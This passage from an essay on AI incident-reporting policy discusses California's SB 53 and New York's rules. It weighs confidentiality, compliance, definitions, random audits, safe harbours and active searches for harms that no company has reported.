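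A better objection is that a detailed report could reveal an unrepaired security flaw or a trade secret, and that a company will write less if it expects its reports to be used in a lawsuit. California therefore exempts incident reports from its public records law. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from noticing mistakes. Researchers found duplicates in the federal data on self-driving car crashes because the government publishes individual filings. Nobody outside the state government will be able to check California's reports this way, because the state will publish only anonymised totals.

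Mandatory reports will probably be incomplete and hard to compare for years. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, defends SB 53 as a way to generate evidence while AI is changing too fast for lawmakers to know what to regulate. The law can do that only if companies file reports. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. California's first annual report could therefore be almost empty, and readers wouldn't know whether the cause was safe models, a high reporting threshold or companies failing to report.

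The case for mandatory reporting is strong for failures inside AI companies, because there is often no other reliable source of information about them. It is much weaker for harms to users that develop slowly, which companies may not recognise as incidents.

### What better rules would require

SB 53 does not require exposure figures, but regulators could ask for them with every report, or at least every quarter. For control incidents, the figure could be the number of hours a company's agents had run.

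Common definitions would let regulators combine their counts. The Hugging Face attack fits the federal description of a control incident, counts as a serious incident under the EU's non-binding guidance, and falls below California's threshold. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on what an AI incident is. The definitions would also need regular revision so that they don't stay tied to old scandals. California's Department of Technology must review three of SB 53's definitions every year, but "critical safety incident" isn't one of them. New York's new office can make rules, so it should be able to adapt more easily.

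Random audits would show how many reportable events companies leave out. Inspectors could go through a company's logs for randomly chosen days, decide which events it should have reported, and check whether it did. If they found 50 such events and the company had reported 20, the reporting probability would be about 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26% to 54%. A company that had filed 60 reports that year would then have had about 150 reportable events, or somewhere between 110 and 230. Audits would also show whether a company with many reports had more failures or was more diligent about reporting them. Audits would work only if companies had to keep these logs, as GovAI recommends.

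A safe harbour could encourage companies to report near misses. In US aviation, pilots can report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. An AI version could bar courts and regulators from using a report as evidence but let them establish the same facts in other ways. It should not cover deliberate violations, because companies could then break the rules on purpose and avoid penalties by filing a report.

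Regulators could remove trade secrets from each report and publish it after a delay, once the company has fixed any security flaw. New York's regulator will be able to pass reports to other authorities, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and California's already can. Sharing reports this way would help officials respond to an incident, but outside researchers would still need public records to check the count.

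Active searches are the only remedy that can find harms no company has noticed. A regulator could pay hospitals to ask a random sample of psychiatric patients about chatbot use, or test lending models with pairs of invented applicants. It could then compare the results with the reports it had received. These searches cost far more than a web form, so a regulator would have to choose a few harms to search for each year. To avoid repeating the press's selection biases, it could reserve part of the budget for harms that nobody has complained about.
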